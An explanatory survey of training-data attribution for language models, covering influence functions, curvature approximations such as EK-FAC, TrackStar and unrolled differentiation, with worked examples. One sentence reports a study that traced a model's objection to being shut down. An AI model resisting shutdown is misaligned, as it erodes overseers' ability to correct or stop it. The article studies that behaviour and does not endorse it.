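# Training-data attribution: tracing a language model's abilities to their sources

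## What does it mean to trace an ability to its training data?

Training-data attribution is the attempt to estimate how much each piece of training text contributed to something a language model does. This may be a single answer, such as the name of a country's capital, or an ability, meaning anything a model can do that is measurable as performance on a task, such as adding two numbers or translating from Turkish. The main technique comes from 1970s statistics. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to neural networks in 2017, and since 2023 researchers have applied it to language models with billions of parameters.

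### How a model comes out of its text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on where models' data comes from, reports that OpenAI's first GPT model had 117 million parameters in 2018 and that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has a trillion.

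Pretraining sets these numbers. Developers start from random parameters and run the model over passages from a corpus, a very large collection of text that comes mostly from the web. At each position the training program compares the prediction with the token that really follows and computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of one half costs 0.69, a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6, and certainty costs nothing. Over a whole passage the costs add up:

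L(z, θ) = −Σₜ log P(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁; θ)

Here z is the passage, zₜ is its t-th token and θ stands for all the parameters. The program then computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter were increased slightly. It adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch of passages.

A model develops abilities such as arithmetic or Turkish through many small updates to its parameters. Each update combines the effects of many passages and builds on the earlier updates, so nothing in the finished parameters links back to the text by default, as Hohensinner and colleagues note. The training text is also too large to read through. FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web text, contains 15 trillion tokens. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion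 tokens in the full training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In this field, a document is whatever unit of text receives a score, such as a web page, a passage of 512 tokens or sometimes a sentence.

### The missing document

What would the model do if a given document had not been in the corpus? This counterfactual is the centre of the subject. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, put it the other way round and asked what would change if a document were added, which for a small enough change is the same question with the sign reversed. The exact way to answer is to train the model twice, with the document and without it, and compare. The difference is the leave-one-out effect:

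leave-one-out effect of z = f(θ₋z) − f(θ)

The parameters θ come from training on all the data, and θ₋z from training on all of it except z. The function f is any measurable quantity of a model, such as its loss on a particular answer. Training is partly random, for instance in the order of the passages, so strictly speaking the effect is an average over many such pairs of runs.

Removing a document is only one change a developer might consider. They might also give it slightly more weight, or swap one mixture of sources for another. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) stress in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that these are different counterfactuals, and that an estimate for one does not support conclusions about another. A document can help an ability form early in training but be redundant by the end, when adding more of it would do little.

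One reason to trace an ability to its training data is that a correct answer does not show how the model arrived at it. Researchers normally check for real generalisation by testing a model on questions they kept out of training, but *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) points out that web-scale corpora often contain the test questions already. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) argues that tracing provides another check. If a model splices together remembered passages, the most influential documents should contain nearly the same statements as its answer. The model has picked up something more general if those documents share only a theme or a method with the answer. The paper applies this argument to, among other things, a model's objection to being shut down.

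Another reason is to find where unwanted behaviour comes from. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues traced toxic language in a 160-million-parameter model. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents cut it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. When the researchers scored individual tokens instead of whole documents and suppressed about 2% of them during pretraining, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten.

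The most ambitious reason to trace abilities to training data is to anticipate abilities that nobody has tested for. Tests cover only the abilities their designers thought of, and a corpus of trillions of tokens contains material for far more skills than that. If researchers knew which kinds of text contribute to which abilities, they could in principle examine a corpus and infer some of what a model trained on it may be able to do.

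### Why nobody simply retrains

Measuring the leave-one-out effect of every document takes one training run per document, and pretraining a large model is expensive to do even once. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) used a model with eight billion parameters and a corpus of 365 million passages. Even if each run took only one day, doing one run per passage in sequence would take a million years.

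Researchers therefore use approximate methods, which fall into three families. Retraining methods train models on a limited number of random subsets of the data and fit a simple formula that predicts a model's behaviour from the documents it was trained on. Gradient methods train one model and use its gradients to estimate what retraining would have done. The influence function, the subject of the next section, is a gradient method. Text matching searches the corpus for passages that resemble the output, without using the model, and needs by far the least computation. The OLMoTrace system finds word-for-word matches for a typical response across all 4.6 trillion tokens of its corpus in about four and a half seconds.

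In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) still describe finding the training data that most influenced an output as a fundamental open problem.

### Text that supports and text that causes

People who ask "where did the model get that?" may want text that supports the output or the training text that influenced it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave these two kinds of attribution the names still in use in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution looks for supporting text, as a citation does. That text need not come from the training data, and the same sources would serve if a different model produced the same sentence. Contributive attribution, which is what "training-data attribution" means, looks for training text that made a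 difference to the output, judged against a model trained without it.

In practice, the passages that state a fact can differ from those that most influence a model's answer, and Chang and colleagues measured the difference. For 5,415 factual prompts, they searched the whole corpus for relevant passages using BM25, a standard search-engine formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query, and TrackStar, their own gradient method. BM25 put a passage stating the fact among its top ten for 84.5% of the prompts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. They then trained the finished model for one more step on each retrieved passage and checked how much the probability of the right answer rose. The average gain was 0.83% for BM25's passages and 2.11% for TrackStar's.

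In a smaller search over Wikipedia sentences, even sentences the dataset marks as stating the fact moved the model less than the sentences TrackStar selected (0.52% against 0.90%). For example, when the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different man with the same first name, a political scientist in California. The model may well have been guessing from the name, since names are evidence of nationality.

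This test somewhat favors gradient methods, since the extra training step is itself a gradient step. It also adds text at the end of training, whereas the leave-one-out effect is defined by removing it from the start. Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss. A matching passage shows only that the words were in the corpus. In one demonstration by Liu and colleagues, OLMo solves a competition mathematics problem, and a line of its calculation appears verbatim in the training data. That is suggestive, but they warn against treating any match as a cause of the output, or even as support for it.

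### Turning an ability into a number

To apply any of these calculations to an ability, a researcher first has to choose a query (a prompt with a completion) or a set of test items, and then a number to measure on it. For "two-step arithmetic", the number could be the log-probability that the model assigns to a written-out solution of (7 − 4) × 7. The negative of this log-probability is the loss on the solution, which *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists among the usual targets for language models.

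Gradient methods can't trace accuracy directly because they need a quantity that changes smoothly as the parameters change. Each test item is either right or wrong, so a tiny change to the parameters nearly always leaves the score the same and occasionally flips an item. Accuracy is also noisy, which would hide the effect of one document. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports that the scores of a model with 13 billion parameters fluctuated from checkpoint to checkpoint throughout training, in every category of task except translation.

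The drawback of using the loss is that it can change without the model passing any more tasks. On a four-option question, for example, the model might give the right answer a probability of 0.10 and one wrong answer 0.40. If training raises the right answer to 0.30 and leaves that wrong answer at 0.40, the loss falls from 2.30 to 1.20, but the model still picks the wrong answer.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how the correlation between a model's score and its training compute weakens with each step of scoring. They tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated the correlation separately for each question. On a set of science questions called ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute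 for about 90% of the questions. When they rescaled the probabilities so that only the listed options counted, that share fell to about 40%, because the score now also depended on how much probability the model gave to the particular wrong options. Converting the result to right or wrong lowered the share again.

The clearest example of the gap is a small model learning arithmetic. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 152 million parameters on web text mixed with worked sums. They tested it on 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying, a kind they had kept out of training. From each of four points in training, they trained for a further 100 steps, and they repeated that short stretch 48 times, each time leaving out a different 1% of the text.

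| Problems solved at the start of the stretch | Loss on the held-out answers | Typical change in loss from removing 1% of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0.342 | 0.00027 |
| 17 of 200 | 0.101 | 0.00023 |
| 89 of 200 | 0.0067 | 0.00008 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.00055 | 0.000006 |

Most of the drop in loss came as the model went from solving no problems to solving 17. Between the last two rows, the number solved nearly doubled while the loss changed by less than 0.01. Even in the first row, influence scores ranked the 48 removals by their effect on the loss almost perfectly. Tracing can therefore identify the data behind an ability before any test detects it. However, a document with a high score may never have changed whether the model solved a problem.

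Comparisons between whole models support the same conclusion, though they use the loss on general text, which is a less specific measure than the loss on chosen answers. In *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026), two versions of a small model differed by 0.017 in loss and averaged 41.7% and 42.0% across seven tasks. Models of that size score near chance on several of those tasks, so a clear difference in the averages was unlikely. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) provides stronger evidence, because some models with a lower pretraining loss did worse on reasoning tasks after further training.

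Influence scores computed on the loss can also identify text that matters for answering correctly, at least when a quarter of the training data is removed at once. Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, then repeated the training five times without the 2,000 examples with the highest influence scores. Accuracy averaged 38%, compared with 57% when they removed 2,000 examples at random. The test covered a short round of fine-tuning, and they say the same experiment on pretraining data would be enormously expensive.

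The choice of query matters as much as the choice of number. The arithmetic models that Lee and colleagues trained solved up to 99% of a set of problems written as formulas or in the stock phrases of their training text. When the same problems were written in ordinary English, the models solved 2% at best, and they solved none when the prompt called for the answer alone. Whether such a model "can do arithmetic" therefore depends on how it is asked. Matlin and colleagues note more generally that a benchmark samples one facet of an ability and does not define it. An influence score has the same limit, because it applies to particular completions in a particular format.

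## How does an influence function estimate the effect of one document?

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect by letting a document's weight in training vary continuously. Training normally counts every document once. If one document counted 1.001 or 0.999 times instead, the trained parameters would shift slightly, and calculus gives the rate of that shift. Multiplying the rate by the change in weight from one to zero gives an estimate of the effect of removing the document.

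### The derivation

Suppose there are N training documents, and training finds the parameters θ* that make the average loss as small as possible:

R(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)

Now give one document z a little extra weight ε. The best-fitting parameters become a function of ε, which statisticians call the response function:

θ*(ε) = the θ that minimises R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At ε = 0 nothing has changed. At ε = 1/N the document counts twice, and at ε = −1/N it drops out.

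At a minimum the slope is zero, and this holds for each value of ε:

∇R(θ*(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ*(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

H · dθ*/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It has one row and one column for every parameter, and it describes how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. The second term in the equation is the slope that the extra weight introduces. The parameters have to move until the slope of the old loss cancels it, so

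dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The chain rule then carries this movement over to the loss on a query q:

dL(q, θ*)/dε = −∇L(q, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Removal means ε = −1/N, which turns the sign around:

influence score for removing z = (1/N) ∇L(q, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

A positive score means that removing the document would raise the loss on the query, so the document helps. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses this sign convention. Many other papers report the effect of adding weight to the document, which has the opposite sign.

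### What the three factors do

The factor on the right, ∇L(z, θ*), represents the document's push on the parameters. The gradient is near zero for a document the model already predicts almost perfectly, and can be large for one that it finds surprising. The factor on the left, ∇L(q, θ*), measures how sensitive the query's loss is to each parameter. If a document changes only parameters that don't affect the query's loss, its score is zero.

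The inverse Hessian, the middle term of the formula, converts the document's gradient into an estimated change in the parameters. The parameters move very little in directions where the training loss curves steeply, because even a small change there would badly worsen the fit to the rest of the data. A gradient of the same size moves them much further in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

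Including the inverse Hessian can reverse the ranking of two documents. For example, a model might have two parameters, with a curvature of 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second, and a query equally sensitive to both, with gradient (1, 1). Document A has gradient (3, 0) and document B has gradient (0, 1). The dot product with the query gradient is 3 for A and 1 for B. With the inverse Hessian between the gradients, the scores are 0.3 for A and 10 for B.

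### From robust statistics to deep learning

Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied estimators, rules such as the mean or the median that turn a set of observations into a number. The influence curve, "essentially the first derivative of an estimator", describes how the result changes when an observation at a given value gets slightly more weight. For the mean, the change is proportional to the observation minus the mean, so one extreme value can shift the result by any amount, while the median's response is limited. Jaeckel had derived a version of the same calculation in an unpublished Bell Laboratories memorandum in 1972, and Cook used related diagnostics in 1977 to find the observations that most affect a regression.

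Most of that work used small datasets, such as a 1980 study with 24 observations and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the formula to a classifier with 7,840 parameters trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, and their estimates closely matched the results of retraining. They also showed that the inverse Hessian matters in practice. When they left it out for a model that told 1s from 7s, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model classify a test image of a 7. When they used the full formula, they found that many of those training images did harm.

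In another experiment, they trained a model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital, after removing 20 of the 24 children from the data. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. Influence scores for one misclassified child revealed the cause, because the four children in the training data scored 30 to 40 times as high, in absolute size, as the next most influential patients. Inspecting the model's coefficients did not reveal it, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child.

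### A model with one parameter

A small example shows why the formula works and where it fails. The training data are the numbers 2, 4 and 9, each occurring 100 times. The model has one parameter θ, its guess, and the loss on a number x is (θ − x)². The guess that minimizes the average loss is the mean, 5.

Removing one 9 changes the mean to exactly 1,491 / 299, a difference of −0.01338. The gradient of the loss on a 9 is 2 × (5 − 9) = −8, and the Hessian is 2, so the formula estimates a change of (1/300) × (−8) / 2 = −0.01333. The estimate is off by about a third of a per cent.

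To estimate the effect of removing several 9s, one adds up their individual estimates, and the error grows with the number removed:

| Number of 9s removed | Actual change in the parameter | Sum of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01338 | −0.01333 |
| 10 | −0.138 | −0.133 |
| 50 | −0.80 | −0.67 |
| 100 | −2.00 | −1.33 |

The formula uses the Hessian for all 300 numbers, even when estimating the effect of removing all hundred 9s. The Hessian for the remaining 200 numbers is two thirds as large, and dividing −1.33 by two thirds gives the correct change of −2. For additions, the formula overestimates the change. Adding a hundred more 9s would move the mean by 1, but the formula again gives 1.33.

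Suppose the query is the number 8, on which the model's loss is 9. Removing one 9 from the training data raises that loss by 0.0804, and the formula gives 0.08. Removing all hundred 9s raises it by 16, but the summed scores give 8. The gap is wider than it was for the parameter because the query's loss also curves as the parameter changes.

Each 4 has a score of −0.02 and each 2 has a score of −0.06, so all 300 scores add up to zero. This is true for any query at an exact minimum, because giving every document the same extra weight doesn't move the minimum. An influence score therefore measures a document's contribution relative to the rest of the data, not its share of a fixed total.

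Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found the same underestimation in real data. They built 1,700 groups of related examples from each of five datasets, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the data, and retrained simple classifiers without each group. The summed scores were mostly too small, but they ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. Recomputing the Hessian from the remaining data removed most of the error, but this must be repeated for every group.

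Influence estimates may not rank groups of documents correctly. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial cases in which the estimate even had the wrong sign. For copies of a single example, the estimate most understates the effect of removal when little of the remaining data constrains the parameters in the same direction. Removing all the Turkish text from a corpus would probably cause this problem, because Turkish documents can substitute for one another only while some remain. Estimates for a large group therefore call for more caution than estimates for one document among many.

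### Why neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it, but neither is true of a large neural network.

If the example's parameter is split into two, so that the model's guess is a + b, the loss no longer has a single lowest point, because every pair that adds up to 5 fits equally well. Raising a and lowering b by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the loss has no curvature in that direction. The Hessian therefore has no inverse, for the same reason that you can't divide by zero. Ordinary gradient descent ends at (2.5, 2.5) if it starts from (0, 0), and at (4, 1) if it starts from (3, 0). Removing a 9 determines the new sum but not the new pair, so a query that depended on a alone would have no definite answer. Large networks have the same problem, because many settings of their parameters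 fit the training data equally well but can behave differently on other inputs.

Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, partly to save compute and partly to avoid overfitting. The derivation requires the slope of the training loss to be zero, but at that point it is not. The loss may also curve downwards in some directions, and in those directions the inverse Hessian gives the estimated movement the wrong sign.

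Suppose training in the original example had stopped early, at θ = 4.5. If a researcher removes one 9 and resumes training, the parameter settles at 4.987. Removing a 9 should lower the parameter, but it rises by 0.487 because finishing the training has a much larger effect than removing the number.

### Damping, and a different curvature matrix

Koh and Liang ran into both problems with a small image network that had not converged after 500,000 steps. They added a small constant λ to every diagonal entry of the Hessian, which is called damping, and used (H + λI)⁻¹ in place of H⁻¹. The predicted and actual changes in loss then had a correlation of 0.86. They measured the actual changes by continuing training from the existing parameters instead of retraining from scratch, which is an easier test for the formula because it is a local approximation around those parameters.

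Damping has an exact meaning, even though it looks like a numerical patch. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) repeated the derivation with a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ*‖² on the distance from the trained parameters and obtained the damped formula. A researcher who uses it is estimating how the model would respond if its parameters were kept near their trained values.

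In the model with two parameters, the constant λ makes the formula give a single pair. With λ = 0.001, removing a 9 lowers a and b by 0.006665 each, so their sum falls by 0.01333 as before. The constant has almost no effect in directions where the curvature is much larger than λ, but it limits movement in directions where the curvature is much smaller. Bae and colleagues found that a larger λ makes the linear estimate more accurate but takes its target further from ordinary retraining.

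A small λ cannot cure strongly negative curvature, so researchers also replace the Hessian itself. The curvature of a network's loss has two sources. The loss curves as a function of the network's outputs, which in a language model are the raw scores it gives to each possible next token. The outputs, in turn, are curved functions of the parameters. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps the first source and treats the outputs as if they changed in straight lines:

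G = average over the training data of Jᵀ H_out J

The matrix J lists how fast each output changes with each parameter, and H_out is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. The usual loss for language models never curves downwards as a function of the outputs, so neither does G. Adding λ then guarantees an inverse. The repaired influence score is

(1/N) ∇L(q, θˢ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ)

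where θˢ stands for the parameters at which training actually stopped.

### The proximal Bregman response function

It remained unclear what the repaired formula estimates when θˢ is not a minimum. Bae and colleagues answered this by constructing a training objective for which it is one. They replaced the loss on each training example with a measure of how far the network's output y has moved from its present output yˢ, the Bregman divergence:

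D(y, yˢ) = L(y) − L(yˢ) − ∇L(yˢ)ᵀ (y − yˢ)

This is the height of the loss curve above the tangent drawn at the present output. It is zero when the output has not changed and cannot be negative. In effect, the network now trains on its own current predictions in place of the true answers. The full objective is

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ D(yᵢ, yᵢˢ) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

and its solution, as a function of ε, is the proximal Bregman response function. "Proximal" refers to the last term, which keeps the parameters nearby. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out why the construction works. Both penalties vanish at θˢ and are never negative, so θˢ is a minimum at ε = 0 however early training stopped. The original derivation then goes through, step by step.

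For the model that stopped at 4.5, the divergence is (θ − 4.5)². This is smallest at 4.5, so the parameter does not move on towards 5, and the comparison no longer includes the effect of further training. If we ignore the small penalty on distance, removing one 9 changes the parameter by −0.01505, and the formula estimates −0.015.

At θˢ, the divergence has zero slope with respect to the outputs, so the term containing the outputs' own curvature vanishes, leaving exactly the Gauss-Newton matrix G. This is why *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped Gauss-Newton formula as the exact influence for a different object, rather than an approximation to the old one. The formula is exact only for the rate of change at ε = 0. Estimating the effect of removing a whole document still requires extrapolating along a straight line, as it did with the 9s.

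To check how much this explains, Bae and colleagues trained five image networks on handwritten digits and, for each network, removed 20 random training examples one at a time. The correlations between the formula's estimates and the actual results were between −0.55 and 0.45 for retraining from scratch, between −0.28 and 0.51 for continued training from the existing parameters, and between 0.81 and 0.99 for the proximal Bregman response function. The contrast is large, although 20 examples per network is a small sample and the rank correlation for one network was only 0.52. In a small two-layer language model, stopping before convergence caused the biggest part of the gap between the formula and retraining.

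### The question has changed

The repaired formula starts from the finished model and estimates how the query's loss would change if the document counted for slightly less, while the parameters and the predictions on the training data stayed close to their current values. This is narrower than the original question of how the model would have turned out if it had been trained without the document.

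Bae and colleagues argue that this is often the better question. Someone looking for mislabelled examples isn't interested in what further training would do, and results from retraining mix the two effects. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the leave-one-out effect is also very sensitive to the randomness of training and tends to miss effects that documents produce only as a group.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian by adding random noise to the parameters around their trained values and recording how the losses vary. If the loss on a document rises and falls together with the loss on the query, the document counts as helpful. For the one-parameter model, the covariance between the loss on a 9 and the loss on the query 8 is 0.08, the same as the influence score. The method works even when the Hessian has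 no inverse, and it captures some effects that a straight-line estimate misses. But Kreer and colleagues keep the samples near the trained parameters with the same kind of penalty that damping adds, so their estimate is also local and does not answer the original question either.

The restriction matters most when tracing the origins of abilities. A document that helped an ability form early in training can score close to zero if the finished model easily predicts it. Grosse and colleagues, who used the repaired formula on language models, expect it to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits or a wholesale rearrangement of what a network has learned. They tested their calculation against the proximal Bregman response function, but acknowledge that this test does not show how well that function reflects training.

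## How is the calculation carried out for models with billions of parameters?

Two parts of the influence formula become very hard to compute in a large model. The first is the curvature matrix, whose size grows with the square of the number of parameters. For the largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied, with 52 billion parameters, the matrix would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Storing them at two bytes each would take 5.4 billion terabytes.

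The second is the document gradient, because a complete search needs one for every document in the corpus. Grosse and colleagues estimate that computing them all would cost about as much as pretraining, which was millions of dollars for models in 2023. A simple implementation would incur that cost again for every query.

### Using the inverse without computing it

The score requires only the product of the inverse matrix and a gradient, so a program doesn't need the inverse matrix itself. It can compute this product for the query's gradient, which gives a single vector, and then take the dot product of that vector with each document's gradient. The difficult step then happens once per query instead of once per document.

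Koh and Liang did this step with an iterative algorithm called LiSSA. It starts from the query's gradient v and repeats

rⱼ = v + (I − α(G + λI)) rⱼ₋₁

where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, λ is the damping constant and α is a small step size. Each repetition needs only the product of G with a vector, which a program can get from a batch of text without ever storing G. After enough repetitions, α times the result approaches (G + λI)⁻¹v.

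This can take many repetitions, because the step size has to be small enough for the steepest direction, which makes progress slow in the flat ones. In the earlier example with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, α can be at most 0.1 (ignoring damping), and the flat direction then needs about 460 repetitions to come within 1% of the right answer. A neural network can need thousands, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and the whole process has to be repeated for every new query.

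Grosse and colleagues approximated G once for each model using EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), a technique from 2018, and reused the approximation for every query.

EK-FAC first treats the network's layers as independent by setting to zero every entry of G that links parameters in different layers, which leaves one block for each weight matrix. Grosse and colleagues scored only the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. They left out the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, and acknowledge that this probably misses some influence.

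A single block is still too large. A weight matrix with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, a typical size in a model with eight billion parameters, has 67 million weights, so its block has 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries. But the gradients have a simple structure. For one token, the gradient of the weight joining input i to output j is aᵢgⱼ, where a is the vector of inputs to the layer and g is the gradient of the loss at its outputs. If the inputs and the output gradients varied independently, the block would split into two small matrices:

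average of (aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ) ≈ A ⊗ S

Here A is the average of aaᵀ and S is the average of ggᵀ. The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. A and S together have 285 million entries, about 16 million times fewer than the full block. The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so only the small matrices need inverting.

The inputs and output gradients are not independent, and the error can be large. Take a layer with one input, a, and one output, whose gradient is g. On half the tokens a is 1 and g is 3, and on the other half a is 3 and g is 1. The averages of a² and g² are both 5, so the split gives a curvature of 25. The true value is 9, because a²g² equals 9 for every token.

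The "eigenvalue correction" is meant to address this. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of A and S as its directions, but measures the curvature along each one directly, as the average squared gradient in that direction over a sample of text. In the example, this gives 9. The correction needs one extra number per weight, and damping then only requires adding λ to each of these numbers. Grosse and colleagues set λ to a tenth of their average in each layer.

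Two details make the measurement match the Gauss-Newton matrix more closely. The program computes these gradients for tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, not for the tokens that follow in the text. It also sums the gradients over a whole passage before squaring them, because tokens in the same passage are related. If the gradients of all 512 tokens in a passage pointed in the same direction, the curvature would be 512 times what independent tokens would give.

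EK-FAC needs a lot of memory. For the weight matrix above, the stored factors take up 5.25 times as much space as the weights, and Grosse and colleagues had to divide the blocks further for their largest models. But its scores agreed with the proximal Bregman response function about as well as LiSSA's did, and it was orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries.

### Fewer documents, or more queries at once

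With the curvature handled, most of the remaining cost lies in the document gradients. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce it.

One shortcut was to compute gradients only for passages that share words with the query. The filter scored passages with TF-IDF, a search-engine measure that gives more weight to rare words, and kept the 10,000 best for each query. This reduces computation, but it assumes that influential passages share vocabulary with the query. A passage that influences the answer only through a shared theme is left out of the influence calculation. If two queries have different influential passages, the word filter may be the only reason.

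Grosse and colleagues also used query batching, which computes each document's gradient once, compares it with many queries and then discards it. This works because the gradient doesn't depend on the query. However, all the query vectors have to stay in memory, and each is as large as the part of the model being scored. Grosse and colleagues compressed them by replacing each matrix in the query vector with an approximation of rank 32, meaning a sum of 32 products of two vectors. For the matrix with 67 million weights, this takes about 655,000 numbers, roughly a hundredth as many. The compression barely changed the scores on the 52-billion-parameter model and let hundreds of queries fit in memory at once.

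Even so, they could search only part of the pretraining corpus. From a first scan, they estimated that for most queries, searching about five million random passages would turn up ten as influential as the ten best from the word filter. They scanned at least ten million 512-token passages, or about five billion tokens.

### TrackStar: compute each gradient once and keep it

Query batching only helps with queries that the researcher has chosen in advance. Anyone who thinks of a new one must compute all the document gradients again. TrackStar, the method that Chang and colleagues built, stores a compressed gradient for every document, so that a later query needs only one new gradient and a search through the stored ones. Each document and each query goes through the same steps:

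1. **Optimizer correction.** The program computes the gradient of the loss for all parameters except the token embeddings. It divides each entry by the typical size of that parameter's gradient, which the training optimizer has already recorded. Otherwise a few parameters with unusually large gradients would dominate the comparison.
2. **Random projection.** It multiplies the gradient by random matrices to shrink it from billions of numbers to 65,536. Random projection roughly preserves dot products, so two gradients that were similar before remain similar afterwards.
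3. **Curvature correction.** It multiplies the short vector by R^(−1/2), where R is an estimate of the Hessian in the projected space. Applying half of the correction to the document and half to the query has the same effect as putting R⁻¹ between them.
4. **Unit length.** It scales the vector to length one. The influence score is then the dot product of the two vectors, which lies between −1 and 1.

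A random matrix that shrank the whole gradient in one step would be larger than the model. Chang and colleagues therefore grouped the weights into 16 blocks and multiplied each block's gradient matrix W by a random matrix on each side, which gives the 64-by-64 matrix P₀WP₁ᵀ. Each of these smaller matrices has 4,096 entries, so the 16 blocks together reduce the gradient to 65,536 numbers.

The estimate R is a mixture:

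R = λR_eval + (1 − λ)R_train

R_train is computed from the gradients of training documents and R_eval from the gradients of the queries. (Here λ is a mixing weight, not the damping constant.) The formula includes R_eval because many of the factual prompts shared a template, such as "was born in the city of:". Without it, the search tended to return documents that resembled the template but were unrelated to the fact. With λ at 0.99, the correction reduces the weight of roughly the 1,000 directions that the queries have most in common. A single query or a mixed set has no such template to remove, so one would use R_train alone.

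Once gradients are scaled to unit length, the score measures only whether a document and a query would move the parameters in similar directions. Unlike the influence function, it no longer estimates how much the loss would change. Long documents have large gradients, and without the scaling they dominated the top of the rankings regardless of subject. Chang and colleagues tested the effect of scaling with the one-step training test described earlier. The average gain was 0.04% with the optimizer correction alone. Adding unit length raised it to 1.95%, and adding the mixed curvature estimate raised it to 2.11%.

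The projection makes it possible to store an entire corpus. At two bytes per number, the arithmetic for Chang and colleagues' corpus and model is:

| | Numbers per passage | Storage for 365 million passages |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradients | 8,000,000,000 | 5.8 exabytes (5.8 million terabytes) |
| Projected gradients | 65,536 | 48 terabytes |

The reported index takes up 87 terabytes, which is consistent with storing each number in four bytes if a terabyte means 2⁴⁰ bytes. Memory limits ruled out longer vectors. Results for the smaller models had begun to level off with vectors of 65,536 numbers, but those for the eight-billion-parameter model were still improving.

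Building the index still requires computing one gradient per passage. This takes roughly half as much computation as training the model, which took two passes through the corpus.

### Differentiating through the training run

EK-FAC and TrackStar both work from the finished model, so they cannot account for when it was trained on a document or what it learned afterwards. The alternative, called unrolling, is to follow a document's effect through the training steps themselves. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that unrolling does not depend on the model having converged.

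Suppose training uses plain gradient descent with learning rate η. When a document gets slightly more weight at step k, the parameters end that step slightly displaced. Every later step then multiplies the displacement by

I − ηH

where H is the Hessian for that step's batch. In the one-parameter model from the last section, the curvature is 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step leaves 80% of the displacement, so after 20 steps only about 1% remains. If the curvature were 0.02, 96% would remain. Early documents can therefore leave a lasting mark in flat directions, while later training erases their effect in steep ones.

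The exact calculation needs the parameters at every training step. Saving them for the eight-billion-parameter model above, which trained for 187,000 steps, would take about three petabytes. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) reviewed earlier work, and the largest model they knew of that exact unrolling had been applied to had 300,000 parameters.

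Their own method, SOURCE, saves only a few checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different points in training. It divides the run into segments and assumes that the average gradient and curvature stay constant within each. The long product of matrices then becomes a simple formula. In a direction with curvature σ, a segment of K steps multiplies the document's gradient by

(1 − exp(−ηKσ)) / σ

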